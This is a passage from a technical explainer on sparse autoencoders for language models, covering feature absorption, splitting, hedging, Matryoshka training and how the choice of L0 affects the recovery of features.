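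Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When the rarer feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the activation of the common feature's latent still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both features were active. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. When the number of active latents is fixed, leaving one inactive means the autoencoder can use another to reconstruct something else.

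### The first-letter experiments

First letters are a good test case for real models because anyone can check which words a "starts with S" latent should fire on. Chanin and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, using the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained autoencoders on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each prompt gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word.

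For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter directly from the activation, and then looked for the latents that best identified that letter. In one layer 3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it.

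Latent 1085, which detects variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had much effect. The model was therefore using the latent's first-letter component as well as its information about "short".

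To measure how often this happened, they collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were silent. They estimated how much switching off each of the other latents would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the average incorrect one. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect met two conditions:

- Its cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025.
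- Its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

This measure probably understates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By layer 18, attention has moved the first-letter information to the position where the model answers, so changing the activation on the original word has little effect.

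### How L0 and width affect absorption

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser and wider autoencoders, but no clear pattern across layers. Karvonen and colleagues confirmed both trends with a revised measure that includes partial absorption and works at every layer. The revised score is the share of the letter's direction that comes from latents other than the main ones. If the main latents supply 0.3 and other latents 0.7, the score is 0.7.

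With their settings, any other active latent that points even slightly towards the probe direction can add to the score, so some of the score may come from chance overlaps. But these overlaps can't explain why the score fell as L0 rose, because a higher L0 should produce more of them.

A likely reason for the trend is that saving an active latent improves reconstruction less when many others are active. By OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, adding one active latent to an autoencoder with 131,072 latents lowers the normalised MSE by about 0.0021 at $k$ = 32 but only 0.0004 at $k$ = 128. Absorption therefore improves reconstruction about five times as much at $k$ = 32 as at $k$ = 128.

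However, raising L0 also makes latents less precise. At a low L0, the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope rarely fired on words starting with the wrong letter, but they missed many words starting with the right one. They missed fewer words at a high L0 but fired on more that started with the wrong letter. *SynthSAEBench* found the same trade-off on artificial data.

Chanin and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in an F1 score, which is high only when both are rare. Average scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z scored highest at the lowest L0, so no single setting suited every letter. None of the autoencoders matched the probes.

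The silent latents also made it harder to change the model's answers. The researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. This edit worked better in autoencoders with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. Even in autoencoders with good average results, it completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. A latent that seems to detect deception could similarly miss cases that a more specific latent had absorbed.

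### Feature splitting

A wider autoencoder can also divide a general concept into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a narrow autoencoder might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a wider one has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found that one Gemma Scope autoencoder had one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l.

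They distinguished splitting from absorption by testing how well the best latents for a letter identified it together. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised the score by about 0.08, while further latents added less than 0.01 each. Splitting was more common at low L0.

Splitting is not necessarily a problem for interpretation, because a researcher can name both latents and use them together to find every L word. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks like a detector for all S words, and its strongest examples do not show that it misses "short".

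The two can still be stages of the same process. If specific latents absorb a general concept on a few words, the general latent fails to fire on those words but still fires on the rest. Once absorption extends to every word, the general latent has nothing left to detect, and the concept remains only as a component shared by the specific latents' directions.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents. The wider dictionary gave more detail about each name but no longer showed that the model treats them as female.

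Very strong sparsity can have the opposite effect and remove the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analysed activations in which several related concepts, such as apple and banana, are present at once. Each concept's direction is the sum of a shared "fruit" direction of length one and a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If $m$ of them are active, using a latent for each costs $\lambda m$ and leaves no error. A single "fruit" latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 m$. It is the cheaper choice when

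$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 m}{m-1}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.50 for two active concepts and 0.28 for ten. With only one active concept, using the general latent never lowers the sparsity penalty, because the specific latent already contains the shared direction. This matches the "short" example.

Zhang and colleagues also call the loss of the specific concepts "absorption", but the first-letter tests measure something different. In their simulations, trained TopK autoencoders switched to the general latent at about the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the autoencoders kept a general latent alongside latents for what was specific to each concept.

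### Why a better frontier can hide more absorption

Comparing autoencoders on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier can favor absorption. Suppose the activation on "short" contains the features "starts with S" and "short", plus a third feature perpendicular to both with a strength of 0.5, and the autoencoder can activate only two latents. If "starts with S" and "short" each use one latent, the third feature is left out, and the squared error is 0.25. With absorption, one latent represents both concepts and the other represents the third feature, so the error is zero. The autoencoder with absorption therefore scores better on the frontier, even though its "starts with S" latent is less reliable.

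The benchmark results fit this explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found that, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most next-token loss of the seven kinds of autoencoder they compared but had a lot of absorption. Autoencoders trained with p-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty to resemble a count of active latents, recovered less loss than gated autoencoders but also had less absorption.

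*SynthSAEBench* also tested matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the true features poorly. As superposition increased, its error fell further while its feature recovery got worse. This more flexible encoder apparently used chance overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

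### How Matryoshka autoencoders work

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss so that general latents have to remain useful by themselves. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 latents into nested dictionaries containing the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder calculates all the latent values, and BatchTopK selects the active ones from the whole dictionary.
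2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the active latents among the first 2,048 only, and the program records the squared error.
3. The decoder adds the active latents from the next group and records the new error, repeating this until it has used the whole dictionary.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the five errors, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main loss is

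$$\sum_m \lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

The early latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they tend to learn common, general concepts. Later latents can add detail, but the smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the activations without them.

In the "short" example, suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in the largest. With separate latents, each of the four smaller dictionaries reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), for a squared error of 1. With absorption, the "starts with S" latent is inactive, so each reconstructs (0, 0), for an error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the input exactly in both cases. Absorption thus raises the total error from 4 to 8, and this increase can outweigh the benefit of having one fewer active latent.

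This protection works only if the general latent comes in an earlier group than the specific one, because the loss doesn't discourage absorption within a group. Consistent with this, three groups gave more absorption than five, and ten gave slightly less than five. But ten groups also worsened next-token loss and the latents' interpretability scores.

### What Matryoshka training gains and costs

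Bussmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with ordinary ones of the same width. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, while normalised MSE rose about 7%, from 0.28 to 0.30. At higher L0s, next-token loss was similar to that of other methods. Training took about 50% longer. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss improved next-token prediction but brought back some absorption.

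Matryoshka latents also shared less information with one another. In the "short" example, absorption makes the two decoder directions overlap by 0.71, while separate latents don't overlap at all. To measure this sharing, Bussmann and colleagues trained small autoencoders on the decoder directions. These explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the largest BatchTopK autoencoder and 42% for the Matryoshka one. Less overlap is not always better, since related features may overlap in the language model too.

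Matryoshka autoencoders also did much better on two tests of disentanglement, which check whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. These gains are now doubtful because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that autoencoders scored lower on some versions of both tests the longer they trained, and concluded that researchers should stop using them. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, so it doesn't undermine that result.

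Artificial data with known features provides better evidence. *SynthSAEBench* contains 16,384 features, about two thirds of them arranged in hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with its general one. Matryoshka autoencoders explained relatively little variance but recovered the true features best. They also did best when the researchers made the hierarchies deeper. Their highest average F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the true labels. The autoencoders had a quarter as many latents as the data had features, which can cause hedging, the blending of correlated features.

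The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders depends on L0 and on the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that they were often no better than other autoencoders above an L0 of 200. Bussmann and colleagues tested them on a small chess-playing model and found no clear advantage at low L0 and somewhat worse results at high L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

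Matryoshka autoencoders also did poorly at the lowest L0s in *SynthSAEBench*, probably because of the dead latents mentioned earlier. The usual auxiliary loss targets the error left by the full dictionary, but a dead latent in the smallest dictionary should help reduce the much larger error left by that dictionary alone. Giving each group an auxiliary loss based on its own dictionary's error left fewer latents dead and improved feature recovery, especially at low L0, but did not fully solve the problem.

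## How the wrong number of active latents mixes features

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another, but a limit on active latents can also mix features that are only correlated, positively or negatively. If the limit forces an autoencoder to leave out an active feature, a latent that includes part of that feature can give a lower reconstruction error than one that represents only its own feature. Training then moves the latent towards the mixture.

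### Two features and one active latent

Suppose a language model has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with value 1 when active. Both are active together on 40% of inputs, each is active alone on 10%, and neither is active on the remaining 40%. The autoencoder has two latents but may activate only one per input, the one whose direction has the larger dot product with the input. It has no biases, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding.

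If the latents have the correct directions, the autoencoder reconstructs a single feature perfectly. When both features are active, it has to omit one, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected error is therefore 0.4.

Now tilt the first latent by an angle $t$ towards the second feature, so that its direction is $(\cos t, \sin t)$, and leave the second latent alone:

- **Both features active:** the first latent has the larger dot product, $\cos t + \sin t$. The error is $2 - (\cos t + \sin t)^2 = 1 - \sin 2t$.
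- **First feature alone:** the first latent no longer matches it exactly, and the error is $\sin^2 t$.
- **Second feature alone:** the second latent reconstructs it perfectly.

The expected error is

$$E(t) = 0.4\,(1-\sin 2t) + 0.1\sin^2 t$$

| $t$ (radians) | Error with both features | Error with the first alone | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.392 |
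| 0.2 | 0.611 | 0.039 | 0.248 |
| 0.72 | 0.009 | 0.435 | 0.047 |

Tilting by a small angle $t$ removes about $0.8t$ of error and adds about $0.1t^2$. Even the slightest tilt therefore lowers the total error, so gradient descent moves away from the correct answer. The error is lowest at about 41 degrees, where the first latent is an almost equal blend of the two features.

Inputs in this example have an average of one active feature, but 40% of them have two, and a fixed limit of one latent per input causes error on those. BatchTopK with an average of one could activate two latents on those inputs and none on the empty ones, and the correct directions would then give no error. With a fixed limit per input, the average number of active features is not enough to tell whether the limit is too low.

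The example also leaves out the decoder bias, the fixed offset that an ordinary autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. Without an offset, giving the first latent a positive component of the second feature reduces reconstruction error if the two features ever occur together. An offset can supply the average amount of the missing feature, so the latent only has to correct for how that amount differs when the latent is active. In the full model, the mixing is therefore positive if the features occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often.

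### Experiments with known features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on artificial activations with known features. They call the average number of active features the true L0.

Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another's features. A bad starting point therefore cannot explain the result.

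When the researchers reversed the correlations, the four latents gained a negative component of feature 0 instead. Stronger correlations caused more mixing, and there was no mixing without correlation. Mixing also increased as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. The pattern was similar, though noisier, when the feature directions overlapped slightly.

Negative mixing could be common in language models because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component. This component helps reconstruction slightly, since Harry Potter is even less likely than usual in a text about French poetry, but it is unrelated to what the latent seems to represent.

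A larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature is active on about a third of inputs and the rarest on about 5%. The researchers trained autoencoders with 50 latents at three sparsity levels:

| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | Every latent matches one feature |
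| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

### Two theorems about too low an L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved two theorems. Both assume perpendicular features of length one, no biases, and the same directions for encoding and decoding.

The first theorem covers two features and one active latent. If the features sometimes occur together, the autoencoder with the lowest expected error mixes them.

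The second covers any number of features and a TopK limit. Suppose that latent $i$ is sometimes among the selected latents while feature $j$ is active but its latent is not selected. Call this event $A$. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$'s direction to latent $i$ then changes the expected error at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

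where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' values. Both are positive, so the error falls. The correct autoencoder is therefore not even a local minimum, and training would leave it from any starting point. In the two-feature example, $P(A)$ is 0.4 and the values are 1, so the slope is −0.8, which matches the gain of $0.8t$.

The event occurs whenever some input has more active features than the limit allows, so the theorem applies to many pairs of features at once. This helps explain why every latent was wrong at an L0 of 5. The theorem does not explain negative mixing. With no biases and only positive values, the slope cannot reverse for negatively correlated features, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that it does. Their trained autoencoders had biases, which can explain both the negative components and the absence of mixing between uncorrelated features.

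### When the correct autoencoder has the higher error

The researchers also built the correct autoencoder by hand, setting its directions equal to the true features. They limited it to an L0 of 5 in the 50-feature model and compared it with the autoencoder trained at that L0. On 100,000 new inputs, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88.

The second figure is about what one would expect, because with 11 features active and five latents allowed, the correct autoencoder omits about six features per input, each with a value slightly below 1. The trained autoencoder completely omits fewer features because each of its latents covers parts of several features.

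The comparison slightly favours the trained autoencoder, because the correct autoencoder had no offset to make up for the average contribution of the missing features. Based on a rough calculation from the feature frequencies, the best offset would lower the correct autoencoder's error by less than 1, so mixed directions must account for most of the gap.

An earlier experiment, described in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, gave a similar result with a smaller gap. It used a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 learned the features perfectly but had an error of 0.53 when limited to four latents. One trained at an L0 of 4 had a lower error of 0.42, even though it mixed the features.

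This seriously undermines the sparsity-reconstruction frontier as a measure of quality, because below the true L0, a method that found exactly the right features would look worse than one that mixed them. At an L0 of 1 in the 50-feature model, the trained autoencoder's latents had almost no relation to the true features, yet it had better reconstruction than the correct autoencoder. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* therefore rejects the idea of a trade-off and argues that the true L0 is the only valid choice.

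An autoencoder with lower error at the same L0 preserves more of the activation with the same number of latents, which matters to a researcher who wants to insert the reconstruction into the model. But the experiments suggest that lower error is evidence of better features only if L0 is high enough for the correct features to reconstruct the activation well, and nobody knows where that point lies in a language model. Small differences in error between training methods at an L0 of 20 or 40 are therefore little evidence that the method with lower error found either better or worse directions.

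*SynthSAEBench* found signs of the same conflict on a larger scale. Strengthening the correlations between features helped most kinds of autoencoder explain more of the variance, but it made their latents slightly less accurate detectors of the true features.

### Hedging when there are too few latents

An autoencoder can also omit a feature because it has no latent for it. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in autoencoders with one latent and two perpendicular features. The latent mainly learned feature 1, which was active on 25% of inputs. The researchers varied how often feature 2 was active when feature 1 was present or absent.

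If the latent has value 1 exactly when feature 1 is active, the best reconstruction of feature 2 is easy to calculate. The offset should equal how often feature 2 occurs without feature 1. The latent should add the difference between that frequency and how often feature 2 occurs with feature 1:

| Relationship | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Best offset | Best component of feature 2 in the latent |
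|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 20% | 0% | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The signs of the trained latents' components matched those in the last column. With independent features, the latent was correct and the offset contained 0.2 of feature 2, as calculated. When feature 2 implied feature 1, the latent's feature 2 component was about a quarter the size of its feature 1 component, slightly more than calculated. With two latents, the autoencoder learned the correlated features correctly, so correlation alone did not cause the mixing.

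A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated and feature 2 sometimes occurred alone. In that case, a latent with a positive component of feature 2 in its encoder also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which raises the penalty. The penalty had no effect when feature 2 never occurred alone, because this extra firing cannot happen, or when the correlation was negative, because a negative component makes the latent fire less.

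Too small a width and too low an L0 cause mixing in much the same way. An autoencoder with too few latents misses a feature on every input. If the L0 is too low, the autoencoder may have the right number of latents but still misses a feature whenever other latents fill the limit on how many can be active. In both cases, the remaining latents can reduce the reconstruction error by predicting the missing feature from the features they already detect.

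Reconstruction error causes hedging, while the reward for sparsity causes absorption. Hedging gets worse as an autoencoder becomes narrower, and absorption gets worse as it becomes wider, so changing the width can't remove both.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents and continued training. They also trained a copy on the same text without adding latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, the old latents' decoder directions should have changed along the new latents' directions. They measured this change relative to the copy and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

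In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. In one case, a single new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets. The old latent that lost the largest component of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

L0 mattered much less than width in these measurements. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more at very low L0, but the effect of L0 was small from about 5 to 200. Low L0 might therefore cause less mixing in language models than in the toy models. But the test adds new latents without increasing how many can be active, so it should mainly detect features that had no latent before, and it could miss mixing between features that already had latents.

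Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but are prone to hedging, because their smallest dictionaries are in effect very narrow autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds a positive component of a specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one, so the right weight can make the two components cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. In Gemma-2-2B, they got better results on several benchmarks by weighting each dictionary at 0.75 times the next larger one. They don't expect a single weight to work for every feature.

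### What happens when L0 is too high

Raising L0 removes the pressure to mix features, but it can make the correct answer one of many that fit equally well. In the two-feature example, the correct directions need an average of one active latent. Suppose that a BatchTopK autoencoder may use an average of 1.1, and that its latents have the directions (0.87, −0.5) and (0, 1). The first latent now contains a negative amount of the second feature, yet the autoencoder can still reconstruct every input perfectly:

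| Input | Share of inputs | Values with correct latents | Values with the wrong first latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 10% | 1, 0 | 1.15, 0.58 |
| Second feature alone | 10% | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both features | 40% | 1, 1 | 1.15, 1.58 |
| Neither feature | 40% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average number active | | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The second latent cancels the negative component when the first feature occurs alone. Many other angles also give zero reconstruction error, so minimizing that error does not favor the correct one.

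Setting L0 too high can spoil fewer latents than setting it too low. If L0 is too high, a latent with the correct direction can stay there, because no other direction gives a lower reconstruction error. But reducing the error when L0 is too low moves latents away from the correct directions.

The damage can still be extensive. In the 20-feature model in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, setting L0 to 6 instead of the correct 5 made some latents slightly wrong, and setting it to 8 damaged most of them. The errors were not systematically related to the correlations between features. When the researchers lowered L0 from 10 to 2 during one training run, the latents for rare features were the most affected while L0 was above 5. All the latents were correct at 5, and those for common features began to fail below it.

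An L1 penalty can also leave far too many latents active. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained ReLU autoencoders on 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions. Some features could occur only together with another, which in theory should lead to merged latents. In 200 runs at ten settings, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none had a latent that closely matched a blend of two. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the fraction of latents active was 10 to 28 times what it should have been.

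In the runs with 256 latents, this meant that about 75 to 123 latents were active on an average input with four to eight active features. More latents were active than there were dimensions, so good reconstruction was very weak evidence that the directions were right. Training for twice as long at one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs with a standard training method, covering all 165 planned settings, also produced no full recoveries or merges.

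These results show that a theorem about the best possible solution may not predict the solution that training reaches. They come from a difficult case, with four times as many features as dimensions and an old type of autoencoder, so they don't show that newer types would fail in the same way.

### Why the starting L0 matters

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether an autoencoder that starts training with the wrong L0 can recover. In the 50-feature model, they changed L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps and kept it there for another 5,000. An autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

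The two-feature example shows how lowering L0 can correct a wrong latent. At an L0 of 1.1, the wrong direction of the first latent doesn't affect the reconstruction error. If L0 falls to 1.0, the autoencoder can no longer activate the second latent when the first feature occurs alone. The expected error without it is 0.033, which falls to zero as the first latent returns to the correct direction, so the correct latent now has a lower reconstruction error than the wrong one.

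The researchers suspect that an autoencoder that starts with too low an L0 gets stuck in a local minimum. By the time L0 rises, each latent has already adapted to cover several features, and small changes to individual latents may no longer help. Starting with a high L0 is therefore safer. Makhzani and Frey's schedule and Anthropic's 2025 recipe also start with a high L0, but they do so to prevent dead latents.

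Training at two sparsity levels at once may also help. In the 20-feature model, the researchers trained the autoencoder on the sum of its errors with four and eight active latents, one below the true L0 and one above it. With equal weights, some hedging remained. When the error with eight latents had 20 times the weight of the other, the autoencoder recovered all the features. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK loss instead gives the smaller weight to the error with more active latents.

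### When one L0 does not suit every latent

JumpReLU autoencoders often reached the correct L0 without being given a target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the 50-feature model with Anthropic's recipe, and a wide range of penalty coefficients gave an L0 close to 11.

The likely reason is that useful latents lower the error much more than useless ones. Most active features in this model have values between 0.7 and 1.3, so including one lowers the squared error by at least about 0.5. Once all the active features are included, another latent lowers it by almost nothing. Any penalty per active latent between these two amounts gives the same L0. Features in a language model probably vary much more in strength, so there may be no clear gap between the two amounts, and L0 would then change more smoothly with the penalty.

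JumpReLU's separate thresholds can also suit sets of latents that no single BatchTopK threshold can. Suppose feature A has a value of 0.5 when active, with false signals of up to 0.2, and feature B has a value of 3, with false signals of up to 1. A's threshold must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and B's between 1 and 3. With a shared threshold of 0.6, A's latent never fires and B's latent fires on false signals, so the same L0 is too low for A's latent and too high for B's.

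Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a possible sign of this mixing in Gemma-2-2B. They measured how strongly ordinary activations pointed along the decoder directions of BatchTopK autoencoders. Most of these values should be close to zero if each latent represents one feature, and mixing should spread them out. The values were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much less so at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of large values also appeared. They suspect that some latents had become purer while others had started to mix features. They also suspect that having a separate threshold for each latent helps JumpReLU autoencoders work better at a high L0.

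### How far the argument carries

The case against a low L0 is strongest when features are linear and sparse, and each is clearly present or absent. The number of active features is then well defined. In a language model, it may depend on the threshold a researcher uses to count a feature as active. For example, if the features on a token have values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, ten of them are at least 0.1 and a hundred are at least 0.01. An autoencoder could reasonably treat the weakest ones as noise. For features that form circles or surfaces, the number of latents needed also depends on how the autoencoder divides the shape.

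The best L0 also depends on width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model. They expected these to learn the 25 most common features, an average of 7.6 of which are active at once. The latents were purest near an L0 of 7.6 rather than 11, but they still contained parts of the rarer features, because a correct L0 cannot make up for missing latents. Autoencoders for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so some hedging is likely at any L0.

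The number of active features also varies between inputs. If the five features in the smallest toy model were independent, three or more would be active on 32% of inputs, although the average is two. A TopK autoencoder with $k$ = 2 would have to omit at least one feature on each of those inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately but expect it to behave like BatchTopK. Their second theorem suggests that a fixed $k$ may need to be higher than the average number of active features. *SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns how many latents to activate on each input, and it activates more for more complex text and images.

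Other theoretical results fit the idea that mixing depends on features occurring together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder with enough latents can recover every feature as the features become extremely sparse, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. Almost every input then has at most one active feature, so features rarely occur together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two trained autoencoders must have nearly the same decoder directions. These include a limit on reconstruction error, nearly perpendicular directions within small groups of latents, and enough variety in which latents are active together. An autoencoder with too low an L0 may exceed the error limit.

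On more realistic artificial data, a suitable L0 was not enough to recover the features perfectly. *SynthSAEBench* has an average of 34 active features, but no type of autoencoder achieved perfect recovery at any L0 tested from 15 to 45. Hedging from missing latents probably contributed to the errors. Changing the strength of the correlations had less effect than changing the amount of superposition. The toy models isolate one cause of mixed latents, but they don't show how much of the mixing in a language model comes from a low L0.

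### A possible effect on steering

Researchers sometimes steer a language model by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations, hoping to strengthen one concept. If the latent contains parts of many correlated features, this strengthens all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this could produce a combination that never occurs in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. Negative components in the latent could be worse, because the opposite of a feature's direction may not represent anything.

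They conjecture that too low an L0 helps explain why steering with sparse autoencoders has often given disappointing results. They did not test this by steering with autoencoders trained at different L0s. The first-letter edits on Gemma Scope worked less well at low L0, which is consistent with the conjecture, but absorption could also explain that result.

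## How to choose the sparsity level

Researchers disagree about whether a sparse autoencoder has a correct L0. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with no knee to mark one L0 as better than its neighbours. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 depends on the task, and suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that each combination of model, layer and width has a correct L0. They put it near 200 for the layers they studied in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and say that most public autoencoders are too sparse.

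In the toy model, where 11 features are active on average, reconstruction error falls almost to zero once L0 reaches 11, so the curve would have a visible knee. A language model's curve can be smooth because its features vary in strength or because other kinds of error hide the knee, so a smooth curve does not settle whether there is a correct L0. The learned directions also change as L0 changes, and reconstruction error does not show when they are correct.

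The estimates of 50–150 and 200 active latents differ because the two groups weighed different measures, which favour different sparsity levels. Width doesn't explain the difference. Narrower autoencoders should need fewer active latents because they represent fewer features, but the higher estimate comes from autoencoders with about 33,000 latents and the lower one mainly from those with 65,000.

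### Explanations, probes and effects in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues tested latent quality in three ways on GPT-2 small, varying both the width and $k$, the number of active latents.

The first test checks whether a simple text pattern can explain when a latent fires. A program takes up to 16 passages that activate the latent and finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it at half strength or more. It then replaces individual tokens with padding to see which ones matter. This produces short word patterns with gaps, which the program checks on new text. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of their predictions that are right.

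Testing both precision and recall matters because a broad explanation can score well on recall alone. One latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted firing on every "stop" still did well on an older score that depended mostly on recall.

Latents were easiest to explain in wide autoencoders with a low $k$. However, the explanation method can express only very simple patterns, so it may underrate latents for more abstract concepts. It also gives high scores to latents that fire almost everywhere, since "always active" is an easy pattern to express.

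The second test measures how well individual latents match known concepts. For each of 61 yes/no tasks, such as identifying a language or a sentiment, the researchers fitted a classifier to each latent separately and kept the best result. Scores improved as $k$ rose, then worsened as it rose further. The classifier used the latent's value before TopK selection, so the test did not penalise a latent for firing too often or too rarely.

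For the third test, the researchers switched off one latent at a time and recorded the change $v_j$ in the model's score for each possible token at the current position and later ones. They estimated how many scores the latent affected with

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j |v_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

If three scores change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, the effective number of changed scores is 9/3 = 3. Latents trained with a higher $k$ affected fewer scores, which is consistent with each latent having a more specific function. In the tested autoencoders, the effective number was 10–14% of all scores, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream.

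The second and third trends reversed at $k$ = 512, where many latents fire on a large share of tokens. These results therefore support choosing $k$ from a range well below the model's 768 dimensions, but they do not identify one best value.

Gao and colleagues also tested how well explanations of the latents preserve the model's predictions. They replaced the latent values with values predicted from the word patterns, decoded them and inserted the result into the model. The next-token loss was lowest for wide autoencoders with a low $k$. More active latents preserve more of the activation, but this doesn't help if a reader can explain too few of them.

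### SAEBench's results by L0

SAEBench covers a wider range of methods and sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven kinds, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to 1,000. They used one middle layer each from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Their main conclusions come from the widest autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, because Pythia-160M represents some of the tested concepts poorly.

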